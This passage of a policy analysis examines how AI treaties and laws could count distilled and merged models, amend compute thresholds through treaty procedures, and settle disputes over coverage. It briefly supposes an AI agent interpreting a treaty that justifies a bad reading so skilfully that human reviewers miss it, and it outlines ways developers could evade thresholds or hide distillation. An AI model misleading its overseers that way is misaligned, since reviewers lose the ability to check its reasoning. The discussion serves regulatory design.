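Of these texts, only New York's RAISE Act named distillation as a reason for covering a model. As first signed in December 2025, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and to any model distilled from one of these if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* gives o3-mini as an example of the small, cheap models that developers often make this way. According to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the clause was also aimed at DeepSeek, which had reportedly distilled American models.

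According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), distillation meant a supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. This definition would have excluded a student as large as its teacher, and a developer could have argued that reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge was not supervised learning. The clause also covered only direct students of a frontier model, so a model distilled from a covered student would have fallen outside it.

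The March 2026 amendments removed the clause on distillation and the $100 million cost condition, and adopted California's wording on later modifications almost verbatim, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul gave a general reason, that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that her office had crossed out the whole bill and replaced it with text close to SB 53. New York probably dropped the distillation clause because California had no equivalent, not because anyone had shown that it wouldn't work.

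The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open-source AI, objected that the clause would require an open-source developer covered by the act to assess the risks of every smaller model distilled from its own, which the group called impossible. But an unnamed source told Transformer that New York had "let China off the hook" by dropping the clause.

### Cases B and D under each rule

Case B, the model distilled from A, took 5 × 10^23 FLOP. None of the rules adds the 5 × 10^26 that went into training A, and the EU guidelines expressly leave out the compute used to train a teacher. They do count the compute the teacher used to write the student's training data, including discarded answers, unless the data are public. Suppose A uses 2 × 10^12 weights to produce each token, at two operations per weight, and wrote 100 billion tokens for B's developer:

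- writing the answers: 2 × (2 × 10^12) × 10^11 = 4 × 10^23 FLOP
- B's total: 5 × 10^23 + 4 × 10^23 = 9 × 10^23 FLOP

This is less than a tenth of the 10^25 floating-point operations above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. B's developer could bring the total back down to 5 × 10^23 by publishing A's answers, which would also help anyone else who wanted to copy B.

The original RAISE Act would not have covered B either. At 40 per cent of rated speed, B's training takes about 350,000 H100-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that costs around $880,000, well below the $5 million minimum. The total would still be under $2 million if it included the cost of running A to write the answers.

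For case D, the merged model, suppose each of the two original models took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The EU guidelines count the compute behind merged weights, so D's total is 1.2 × 10^25, and the AI Act presumes systemic risk although neither original reached the threshold. But if both originals came from one base model that took 5 × 10^24, and each added 10^24 of fine-tuning, the compute actually used was only 7 × 10^24. The guidelines do not specify whether to count the shared base once or twice, and here the presumption applies only if it is counted twice. It is also unclear whether the person who merged the models is a provider, since merging them used almost no compute.

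The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP because the weights of many powerful models are already public. The treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could stop large modifications. The cap seems to apply to each run separately. A hundred runs just below 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, would total almost 10^24 FLOP without anyone's approval, although under the draft's limit on unmonitored chips they would take about two years.

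The table applies these rules to both cases.

| Rule | Counted for B | Result for B | Counted for D | Result for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and RAISE as amended | 5 × 10^23 | Not covered | At most 1.2 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| RAISE as first signed | About $0.9 million of compute | Not covered | At most 1.2 × 10^25 | Not covered |
| EU guidelines | 9 × 10^23 | Basic duties only; no presumption of systemic risk | 7 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 | Depends on how the shared base is counted |
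| MIRI draft | 5 × 10^23 | Needs approval if trained from scratch; banned if built on an existing model | Almost nothing | Not covered |

Simply averaging models' weights is not training under MIRI's definition, but an automated search for the best mixture might be, because the definition includes "other search/learning methods". But testing 1,000 mixtures of a 70-billion-weight model on a million tokens each would take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the monitoring threshold.

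### Counting everything

A treaty could correct this by adding the compute of a model's ancestors to its own total. B would then count as a model of more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and every draft threshold would cover it. But the rule would also count every small adaptation of a large open-weight model as a large model. If the hospital's base model had taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the hospital's three hours of fine-tuning would create a new model above MIRI's limit for a ban. Thousands of students, clinics and small companies make changes of this size, and nearly all of these changes are harmless.

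Distillation would spread this problem further. The web contains so much AI-generated text that almost any new language model learns something from earlier ones. A treaty that counted every teacher model would have to count nearly every major model that has generated text for the public. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data, partly because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other text.

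### The accusations against Chinese companies

A rule on distillation also depends on someone detecting the distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe distillation as a legitimate technique in itself, but claim that these companies broke the American developers' terms of use and bypassed their safeguards.

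China's commerce ministry rejected the allegations the next day as groundless, called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the claims. The state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) added that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory does give details, such as which models each company supposedly copied, but not the account records an outsider would need to check them.

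The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The discrepancy may be a drafting error, or the list may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. It doesn't show that the main allegation is false, but a treaty body would have to resolve it before relying on the list.

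The companies' methods make distillation hard to detect. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, they spread their requests over several providers and used resellers that hid who was asking. If a company collects five million answers through 1,000 accounts over 600 days, each account sends about eight requests a day, which looks like an ordinary customer. The agencies advise American developers to share information with one another, because a campaign that one provider cannot detect may be visible in their combined records.

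Even good records would show only that someone collected the answers, not that they trained a model on them. To establish that, inspectors would need the student's training data. MIRI's draft would give them access by requiring anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP to disclose all its training code and data. But a dishonest developer could have another model reword the answers before training on them. If the teacher is open-weight, the developer can run it on its own chips, so no other company would have any records.

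### Possible repairs

A treaty could cover a derived model if its parent is covered and the new training exceeds a minimum, such as 10^21 FLOP. This rule would exempt the hospital but cover B, because A is covered. It would also cover a student like DeepSeek's if its teacher was covered. To avoid the gaps in New York's clause, the rule should extend to students of students and to students as large as their teachers. But it would depend on proof of a model's ancestry, which developers could hide, and it would not cover D or a small fine-tuning run that removes a model's safeguards.

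An early version of California's vetoed bill SB 1047 defined such changes more broadly. According to the California State Assembly's summary, a "post-training modification" meant changing a covered model's capabilities by any means, including removing safeguards or giving the model new tools. Drafters could use similar wording to decide when a model needs retesting, but it would be too broad for a ban, since connecting a model to a calculator would also count.

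Capability tests on release would avoid the question of ancestry and could cover both B and D, but the number of models would make them expensive. If people published 10,000 derived models a year and each test cost $50,000, testing them all would cost $500 million, mostly spent on harmless models. Inspectors could instead test a sample from each family of models, and any version that became unusually popular or that someone advertised as having no safeguards. They would then miss some dangerous models, in addition to those the tests themselves fail to identify.

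Duties on whoever holds the original weights look more practical, because the holders of the most capable models are few and known. A treaty could require a developer to fine-tune its model for dangerous skills before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and to show inspectors the results. This largely answers the AI Alliance's objection, since the developer would examine the worst version it could make rather than every version that others might make. A developer that keeps its weights private could be required to protect them from theft, keep records of use and report suspected distillation.

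The EU's fraction could help divide responsibility between the original developer and later ones. The European Commission reasons that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications that use more than a third of the original compute will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A third is probably too high for this purpose, because removing safeguards or passing on a skill takes so little compute. A treaty could keep the principle and lower the fraction.

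These duties are mainly effective before publication, because the developer can't recall the weights or control their use afterwards. The developer also can't test its model in combination with models that don't exist yet, so it could miss abilities that emerge when someone merges them. If the person who made D keeps it on a home computer, no release test applies to it, and only the treaty's ban on harmful use covers it.

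## Changing technical annexes without a new ratification

Rules on derived models and the compute thresholds they support both depend on numbers that go out of date. A minimum of 10^21 FLOP for new training might suit the models of 2026 but miss many dangerous models by 2028. Putting such numbers in a technical annex helps only if the parties can change the annex without ratifying it again. But a new number may then bind a country whose legislature never voted on it.

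### Why ordinary amendment is too slow

Parties to a treaty normally adopt an amendment, which takes effect once enough of them have ratified it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this especially hard. Under Article XV, its amendment clause, a third of the parties must first support holding a conference. A majority of all the parties must then vote for the change, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for the amendment must ratify it, and it enters into force 30 days after the last ratification.

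The need for ratification has delayed some amendments to shipping treaties for years and kept others from taking effect. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted changes to its founding convention in November 1993 that entered into force in November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1993). IMO's *Conventions* reports that amendments to the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, were adopted between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. Early shipping treaties usually required acceptance by two thirds of the parties, so each new party raised the number needed.

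Nine years is far too long to leave a compute threshold unchanged. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of almost 20,000 in that time.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties change the limits on those chemicals without ratification. Article 2(9) calls such a change an adjustment and sets out the procedure:

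- The secretariat sends the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
- The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment.
- The UN notifies the parties, and the adjustment enters into force six months later unless the decision sets another date.

*Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause under which the decisions "shall be binding on all Parties", so a state that voted against an adjustment has to comply or leave the treaty.

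An adjustment can be very short. In December 1995 the parties tightened the limit on HCFCs, which industry used as substitutes for more damaging gases. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the formula for each country's limit. The change took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

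Under the Montreal Protocol's original 1987 voting rule, a two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the largest users. The London Amendment of 1990 replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of the other parties. An AI treaty could similarly require separate majorities of states with and without frontier developers. If it weighted votes by computing power instead, the United States alone could probably block any change.

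Adjustments apply only to chemicals the protocol already controls. To control HFCs, another group of substitutes, the parties had to adopt a full amendment in 2016, which required ratification. Under a similar rule, the parties to an AI treaty could lower a ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, which would cover case B, the small distilled model. They could not use an adjustment to start counting the compute a model uses to answer questions.

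### How the Novichok agents joined the list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes, including every change to the schedules that guide inspections. Any party can propose a change. The director-general evaluates it within 60 days, and the 41-state Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. If no party objects in the following 90 days, the recommendation stands. If any party objects, the proposal goes to the conference of all parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus. An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after the director-general notifies them.

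The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after an attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. The dates below come mainly from the decisions reproduced in the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) and from Kelle's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022).

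| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Attackers poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter |
| 30 June 2018 | The same agent poisons two people in nearby Amesbury, and one dies |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals |
| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five additions of its own |
| 14 December 2018 | The director-general evaluates the joint proposal |
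| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects Russia's proposals |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the joint proposal and a modified Russian one by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The director-general notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes enter into force |

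Kelle gives 20 June as the final date, but the official notice from OPCW (2019) gives 7 June, which is exactly 180 days after the notification.

The change took 27 months from the attack. More than seven months passed before any state made a formal proposal, and the procedure then took another 600 days. In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the schedules might need changing, and Russia asked the director-general to draft a change, but only a party can start the procedure. An AI treaty could avoid the wait for a formal proposal by letting its technical body propose new numbers.

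Without objections, the procedure could have finished in about 360 days. The objections added roughly eight months but made agreement more likely. The secretariat had found that one of Russia's five proposed additions did not meet the criteria for the list, and Russia modified it. According to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its opposition to the joint proposal after other states accepted Russia's. Its cooperation was valuable at a time when the parties were bitterly divided over Syria, as the daily reports in the CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) show.

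In August 2020, two months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was not on it. The attack was still illegal because the convention's ban does not depend on its schedules. A ban defined by a compute threshold would lack this protection.

### Silence as consent in shipping

After the SOLAS amendments failed, governments adopted a procedure called tacit acceptance. Under the 1974 version of SOLAS, an amendment to most of the technical annexes counts as accepted two years after the parties receive it, though the IMO's safety committee can choose a different period of at least one year. The amendment fails only if objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Governments that do nothing therefore help an amendment pass, instead of helping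 to defeat it as they did under the old rule. The IMO says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

Tacit acceptance speeds up only the stage after adoption. In April 2025 IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and put a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed requiring explicit acceptance before the vote to adopt the framework that October. BIMCO (2025), a shipping association, reports that many states supported this change, while others insisted on the usual tacit procedure. Some also thought a price on emissions went beyond the scope of the pollution treaty that would contain it.

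IMO members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. On 4 December 2026 they deferred adoption of the framework again, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They will now negotiate a new text, which is planned to enter into force in 2029, two years later than originally intended. In *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, Gao (2026) quotes the IMO's secretary-general defending the delay, partly on the grounds that forcing a decision could complicate later work on verification.

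States readily let silence count as consent to new rules on lifeboats or fire doors, but they are much less willing to do so when a rule could cost an industry billions. A lower compute threshold might stop a company from training its next model, so drafters of an AI treaty should expect the same reluctance.

### Thirty days under MIRI's draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI has a much faster procedure. The director-general of its technical body could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the limits on research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change would last thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve it, and any member could veto it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, which would appoint the director-general and could dismiss them.

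The wording doesn't prevent the director-general from issuing the same change again on day 31. Another clause lets any Council member veto the technical body's decisions, so a member might be able to cancel an emergency change on its first day.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But requiring consensus also makes them harder to tighten. A fixed threshold becomes weaker as training methods improve, so a deadlocked Council would in effect relax the rule. Drafters could reverse this effect by scheduling the threshold to fall, perhaps by a factor of three each year, unless the Council agreed to stop it.

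The other parties would have little influence. They could recommend amendments to the main text, but the Council alone would adopt them, without ratification by anyone else. A country that disagreed could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but only if it gave up its large chip clusters or made them permanently unusable.

### Powers in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act gives an executive body a similar power over its compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that Article 51(3) lets the European Commission amend the threshold for reasons such as more efficient algorithms and hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under authority from the EU's legislators. Either the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the period. Either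 can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold.

California delegates much less. A state department reviews SB 53's definition of a frontier model each year, but can only recommend changes for the legislature to make. If the department finds that a threshold is out of date, the threshold still applies until the legislature amends it.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

The table compares these procedures with the slower estimate of progress, threefold a year.

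| Procedure | Who can stop a change | Time to take effect | Fall in compute needed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | Enough parties to defeat the vote | About 14 months in 1995–96, counting six months' notice | 3.6 times |
| Chemical annex, no objection | Any party can force a decision by the conference | About 12 months | 3 times |
| Chemical annex, Novichok agents | Same | 20 months from proposal | 6 times |
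| SOLAS tacit acceptance | More than a third of parties, or owners of half the tonnage | 18 to 24 months | 5 to 9 times |
| EU delegated act | European Parliament or Council of the EU | 3 to 6 months after the Commission adopts it | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| MIRI emergency change | Any Executive Council member after 30 days, possibly sooner | Immediate | None |

At the faster estimate of sixtyfold a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 57 in the time it takes to change the chemical annex, even if no one objects. Progress can also speed up unexpectedly, as it did with OpenAI's pretraining loss after February 2026.

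Suppose a treaty had been in force in July 2026 and the Hugging Face break-in had persuaded its parties that their compute threshold was too high. If a state had proposed a lower one on 21 July, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure it would have taken effect in July 2027 at the earliest, or in March 2028 if it had met objections like those over Novichok. A treaty that relies on a compute threshold needs a faster procedure than any of the older treaties has, at least for emergencies.

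### Rules that no legislature approved

A faster procedure gives a legislature less chance to examine the change. Defenders of fast procedures reply that a legislature approves the procedure when it ratifies the treaty, much as it lets a domestic agency set limits on pollutants. This is a good answer for obscure nerve agents. According to DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, Australia put the Novichok listing into effect by amending regulations, after officials found that nobody in the country had an interest in making or using the chemicals.

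Changing an annex without a new ratification is harder to justify when the annex sets the compute threshold for a ban. Lowering the threshold from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would extend the ban from large developers to well-funded university laboratories. A legislature that approved the first figure might never have approved the second, even though the amendment changes only one number.

American courts have considered a related problem. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In 2004 the parties approved critical uses in the United States for 2005 and called for existing stocks to be taken into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule allowing new production and imports. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental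 group, sued because it thought the rule allowed more than the parties had permitted.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge, holding that the parties' later decisions were not law enforceable in American courts. Treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions, because an international body would be making American law without Congress, and the court found no sign that Congress had intended this. The court regarded the decisions as political commitments, which other governments could pursue through negotiation.

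The ruling concerned decisions about exemptions, not adjustments under Article 2(9), so it does not show that every annex change would be unenforceable in the United States. The protocol expressly makes adjustments binding, and Congress had defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act to include them. An AI treaty could require each party to pass a similar law before joining. Otherwise, a lower threshold might bind the United States internationally while American companies could still lawfully train models above it at home.

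### Safeguards and their costs

Letting governments opt out of changes protects national consent best. *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces a shipping treaty under which a change to the annex takes effect after 15 months unless a third of the governments reject it within the first 12. A government that does not accept the change is not bound by it. For AI, opt-outs could badly reduce coverage. If most parties lowered a ban's threshold to 10^24 FLOP but one kept it at 10^25, a developer could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in that country and publish the weights for everyone.

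Drafters could instead limit how far a number may move without ratification. If a threshold could fall by no more than a factor of three a year, legislatures would know it could fall at most 243-fold in five years, and companies could plan for the lowest possible figure. But if progress was sixtyfold a year, the threshold would fall behind by another factor of 20 every year. A wider limit would fix that but give legislatures much less assurance about what they were approving.

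Another option is to use the fast procedure only for stricter rules, so that a temporary majority cannot quickly weaken the treaty. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let an official relax its rules by raising the compute threshold. A one-way rule keeps dangerous models covered, but it makes mistakes hard to correct. If the parties set a threshold too low, harmless projects could wait years for an ordinary amendment. Governments that foresee this may refuse to tighten the threshold. Letting the parties relax it by a slower vote, without a new ratification, would reduce that risk. The one-way rule also works only when it is clear whether a change is stricter. For example, replacing a compute threshold with a capability test would cover some new models and release others.

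Expiry dates limit the damage from a bad emergency decision, but they make the rules less stable. Suppose MIRI's director-general lowered the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP and the Council failed to agree on an extension. On day 31, a developer with 10,000 H100s could, at their rated speed, finish a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP in about 14 hours. The run would still need the inspectors' approval, but the ban would no longer prevent it, and restoring the lower threshold the next day would not remove the model. Drafters could avoid this by having an emergency threshold stay in force until the Council voted to end it.

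## Who decides what the treaty covers

Even an up-to-date technical annex can leave doubtful cases. Suppose it covers any model able to complete at least half of the biology tasks in a certain class. Inspectors test a model on 100 of them, and it completes 46. With that sample size, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 56 per cent. The developer's government will argue that the treaty does not cover the model, and a rival government will argue that it does. Both can cite the same sentence of the annex, so the outcome depends on who has the power to decide.

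More exact wording reduces the number of cases in which the treaty's coverage is in doubt but cannot eliminate them. Dörr and Schmalenbach (2012) observe in their legal commentary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, that people will always find something to doubt in the scope of a legal text. Negotiators who perfect a definition but leave the article on disputes vague may therefore have settled less about what the treaty covers than they think.

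### The rules of interpretation

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out how to interpret a treaty. The United States never ratified it but accepts most of it as customary law. Article 31 requires an interpreter to read the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also consider any later agreement among the parties about the meaning, and any later practice that shows such agreement. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. Under Article 32, the interpreter may use records of the negotiations to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

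Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to "develop" a covered model without a licence, and someone makes case D by merging two existing models. An interpreter would consider:

- **Ordinary meaning:** "develop" could mean making a model by any method, or only training one.
- **Context:** if the annex measures models only in training FLOP, the drafters probably had training in mind.
- **Purpose:** a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe should cover a dangerous model however someone made it.
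- **Later practice:** if all the parties had required licences for merged models for years, that would be strong evidence that the word includes merging.
- **Negotiating records:** if a delegation had proposed adding "or merge" and the others had refused, that would be evidence against.

Article 31 does not rank the considerations it lists, so two competent lawyers could reach opposite conclusions about D.

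### Five possible deciders

Drafters can give the final decision on what the treaty covers to each party, a political council, a technical secretariat, a court or tribunal, or a conference of all the parties.

| Decider | Speed | Expertise | Acceptability to powerful states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each party for itself | Immediate | Good on its own systems, poor on a rival's | High |
| Political council | Days to months, or never if a member can block | Depends on its advisers | High for members with a veto |
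| Technical secretariat | Days to weeks | Highest, if it can see the models | Low if its findings are binding |
| Court or tribunal | Years | Good on law, but needs outside experts on AI | Low |
| Conference of all parties | A year or more | Uneven | Low if a majority can outvote them |

Powerful states most readily accept decision-makers that are least independent of them. If each party decides for itself what the treaty covers, as the nuclear powers did over what counted as a test explosion, the parties don't have to submit to a rival's judgement, but they can't rely on the definition.

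AI systems could also do some of the interpreting. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy AI agents built to refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. Such agents would have to interpret the treaty constantly, using either the Vienna rules or special rules written into the text. Agents from different countries might still interpret it differently, for instance because American courts do not always weigh the same materials as the Vienna Convention requires. A very capable agent could also justify a bad reading so skilfully that no human reviewer noticed the flaw. The proposal therefore leaves final authority with independent human experts, so states would still have to choose who decides.

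### Whaling for science

The best example of a court applying an undefined exception is the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic*. The 1946 whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and whaling under these permits is exempt from the later moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan issued permits for an Antarctic programme called JARPA II, and Australia sued.

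Japan argued that the government issuing a whaling permit could best judge whether a programme was scientific. It noted that the whaling convention lets that government set whatever conditions it "thinks fit". The International Court of Justice accepted that a government could choose a permit's conditions, but held that the purpose of the whaling "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". By the end of the hearings, Japan agreed that its decision had to be objectively reasonable.

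The court considered first whether the programme involved scientific research, then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It looked at the number of whales killed, how Japan had chosen its sample sizes, how the catch compared with the target, and what science the programme had produced. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year but took 103 in the last season before the hearings. Officials' private motives did not matter. ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* reports that the court found the programme broadly involved research, but that the evidence did not show its design and implementation were reasonable for achieving its objectives.

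This approach would help with a treaty that exempted AI training for safety research. If a government licensed a training run of 10^25 FLOP under the exemption, a tribunal could require the government to explain why the planned experiments needed that much compute. The tribunal would not have to prove anyone's secret intent, which is the hardest part of a purpose test.

The weakness is that the state writes its own objectives. Gogarty and Lawrence (2017) argue that the court missed an opportunity by judging the programme against Japan's aims instead of interpreting "scientific research". The court had rejected Australia's four criteria for research and declined to offer its own definition. An AI developer could exploit the same gap by declaring that its objective was to study models larger than any in existence, which would justify the largest training run it could afford. A treaty should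 therefore list the research objectives that qualify for the exemption.

The International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body, adopted the court's test for later permits in *Resolution 2014-5* (2014). Japan changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 2015 to exclude disputes over marine life, and left the convention in 2019. The court could hear the case only because Japan and Australia had both already accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China has a general acceptance in force, so an AI treaty would need its own clause sending disputes to the court, and both countries would have to agree to it. The whaling case also took three years and ten months.

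### Gas in a Moscow theatre

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer to settle a doubtful case by vote. On 26 October 2002, Russian forces pumped gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 700 hostages. Arms Control Association's *Russia Uses Opiate-Based Gas on Militants* (2002) cites media reports that the gas killed at least 115 hostages. Russia's health minister waited four days before saying the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid.

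The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". Police may therefore use tear gas, which irritates the eyes and throat for a short time. If "including" means that riot control is only one example of law enforcement, other chemicals might be lawful too, such as fentanyl, which acts on the central nervous system and can stop a person breathing. Fidler (2005) describes how the 2002 Moscow theatre siege drew attention to this part of the convention.

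| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2002 | Russian forces use the gas in Moscow |
| 2008 | Switzerland raises the issue at a review conference |
| April 2018 | The convention's scientific advisers report that such chemicals are not riot control agents and can have a very low safety margin as aerosols |
| March 2021 | The Executive Council recommends a decision |
| 1 December 2021 | The conference of the parties adopts it |

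OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) records the parties' decision that spraying these chemicals as an aerosol is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The parties based this on the current state of science and asked their advisers to keep reviewing it. The document lists 52 co-sponsors. According to the US government's *Condition 10(C) Report*, the United States led the effort, partly because it suspected that Russia and Iran were developing such chemicals for offensive use.

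Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament* reports that the vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. The 85 states in favour were 89 per cent of those voting for or against, but only 44 per cent of the convention's 193 parties. Most opponents called the decision a disguised amendment that bypassed the convention's amendment procedure, and Russia and Iran disassociated themselves from the decision. Some states that did not object to the substance abstained because they disliked the move away from consensus.

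Russia and Iran can find some support in the whaling case. The court refused to treat the Whaling Commission's resolutions as a later agreement on the whaling convention's meaning, partly because some parties, Japan in particular, had not supported many of them. Supporters of the 2021 decision can reply that the Chemical Weapons Convention authorises its conference to take decisions on any matter related to it, while the Whaling Commission's resolutions were only recommendations. No court has ruled on the question. An AI treaty should specify whether a majority's interpretation binds the states that voted against it.

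The decision was also narrow. The International Committee of the Red Cross welcomed it but warned states not to infer that other toxic chemicals, or other ways of delivering them, were acceptable as weapons in law enforcement. If the parties to an AI treaty ruled that merging two models counts as developing a new one, someone might similarly infer that other ways of combining models do not. The parties could explicitly reject that inference in the ruling.

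### The nuclear agency's Board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates inspection from the decision on whether a state has complied. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, inspectors report any non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it must inform the agency's members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association describes the Board as a political body and notes that the agency's statute neither defines non-compliance nor gives criteria for finding it. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls for clarity on what the term covers and how the agency should identify cases. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, had counted six cases by 2022.

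The IAEA Board has twice found Iran in non-compliance and later referred it to the Security Council. The first referral came five months after the finding of September 2005, according to MyJoyOnline, and the second came fifteen months after the finding of June 2025. The second finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Board approved the second referral by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions, and Tehran rejected its legal basis, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed.

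China and Russia voted against the referral but could not block it, because no member of the Board has a veto. They can still veto new measures in the Security Council. Majority voting would make it harder for a few states to block action under an AI treaty, but the nuclear precedent may not apply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only of states without nuclear weapons, so the nuclear powers on the Board mostly judge other countries. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would themselves be the most likely to be accused of violations.

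### Two vetoes in MIRI's draft

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues sends disputes to a political body, the Executive Council, and does not provide for a court. A party that suspects another of a violation notifies that party, the director-general and the Council. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the accuser can ask the Council to step in, and the Council can have the technical body collect documents and hold closed sessions. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the party give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for cyber or military action.

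Deadlines may achieve little on their own. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer another state's request for clarification. In October 2021, Britain and its allies used this procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny. Russia replied with questions of its own, and Jakob reports that each side considered the other's answers insufficient.

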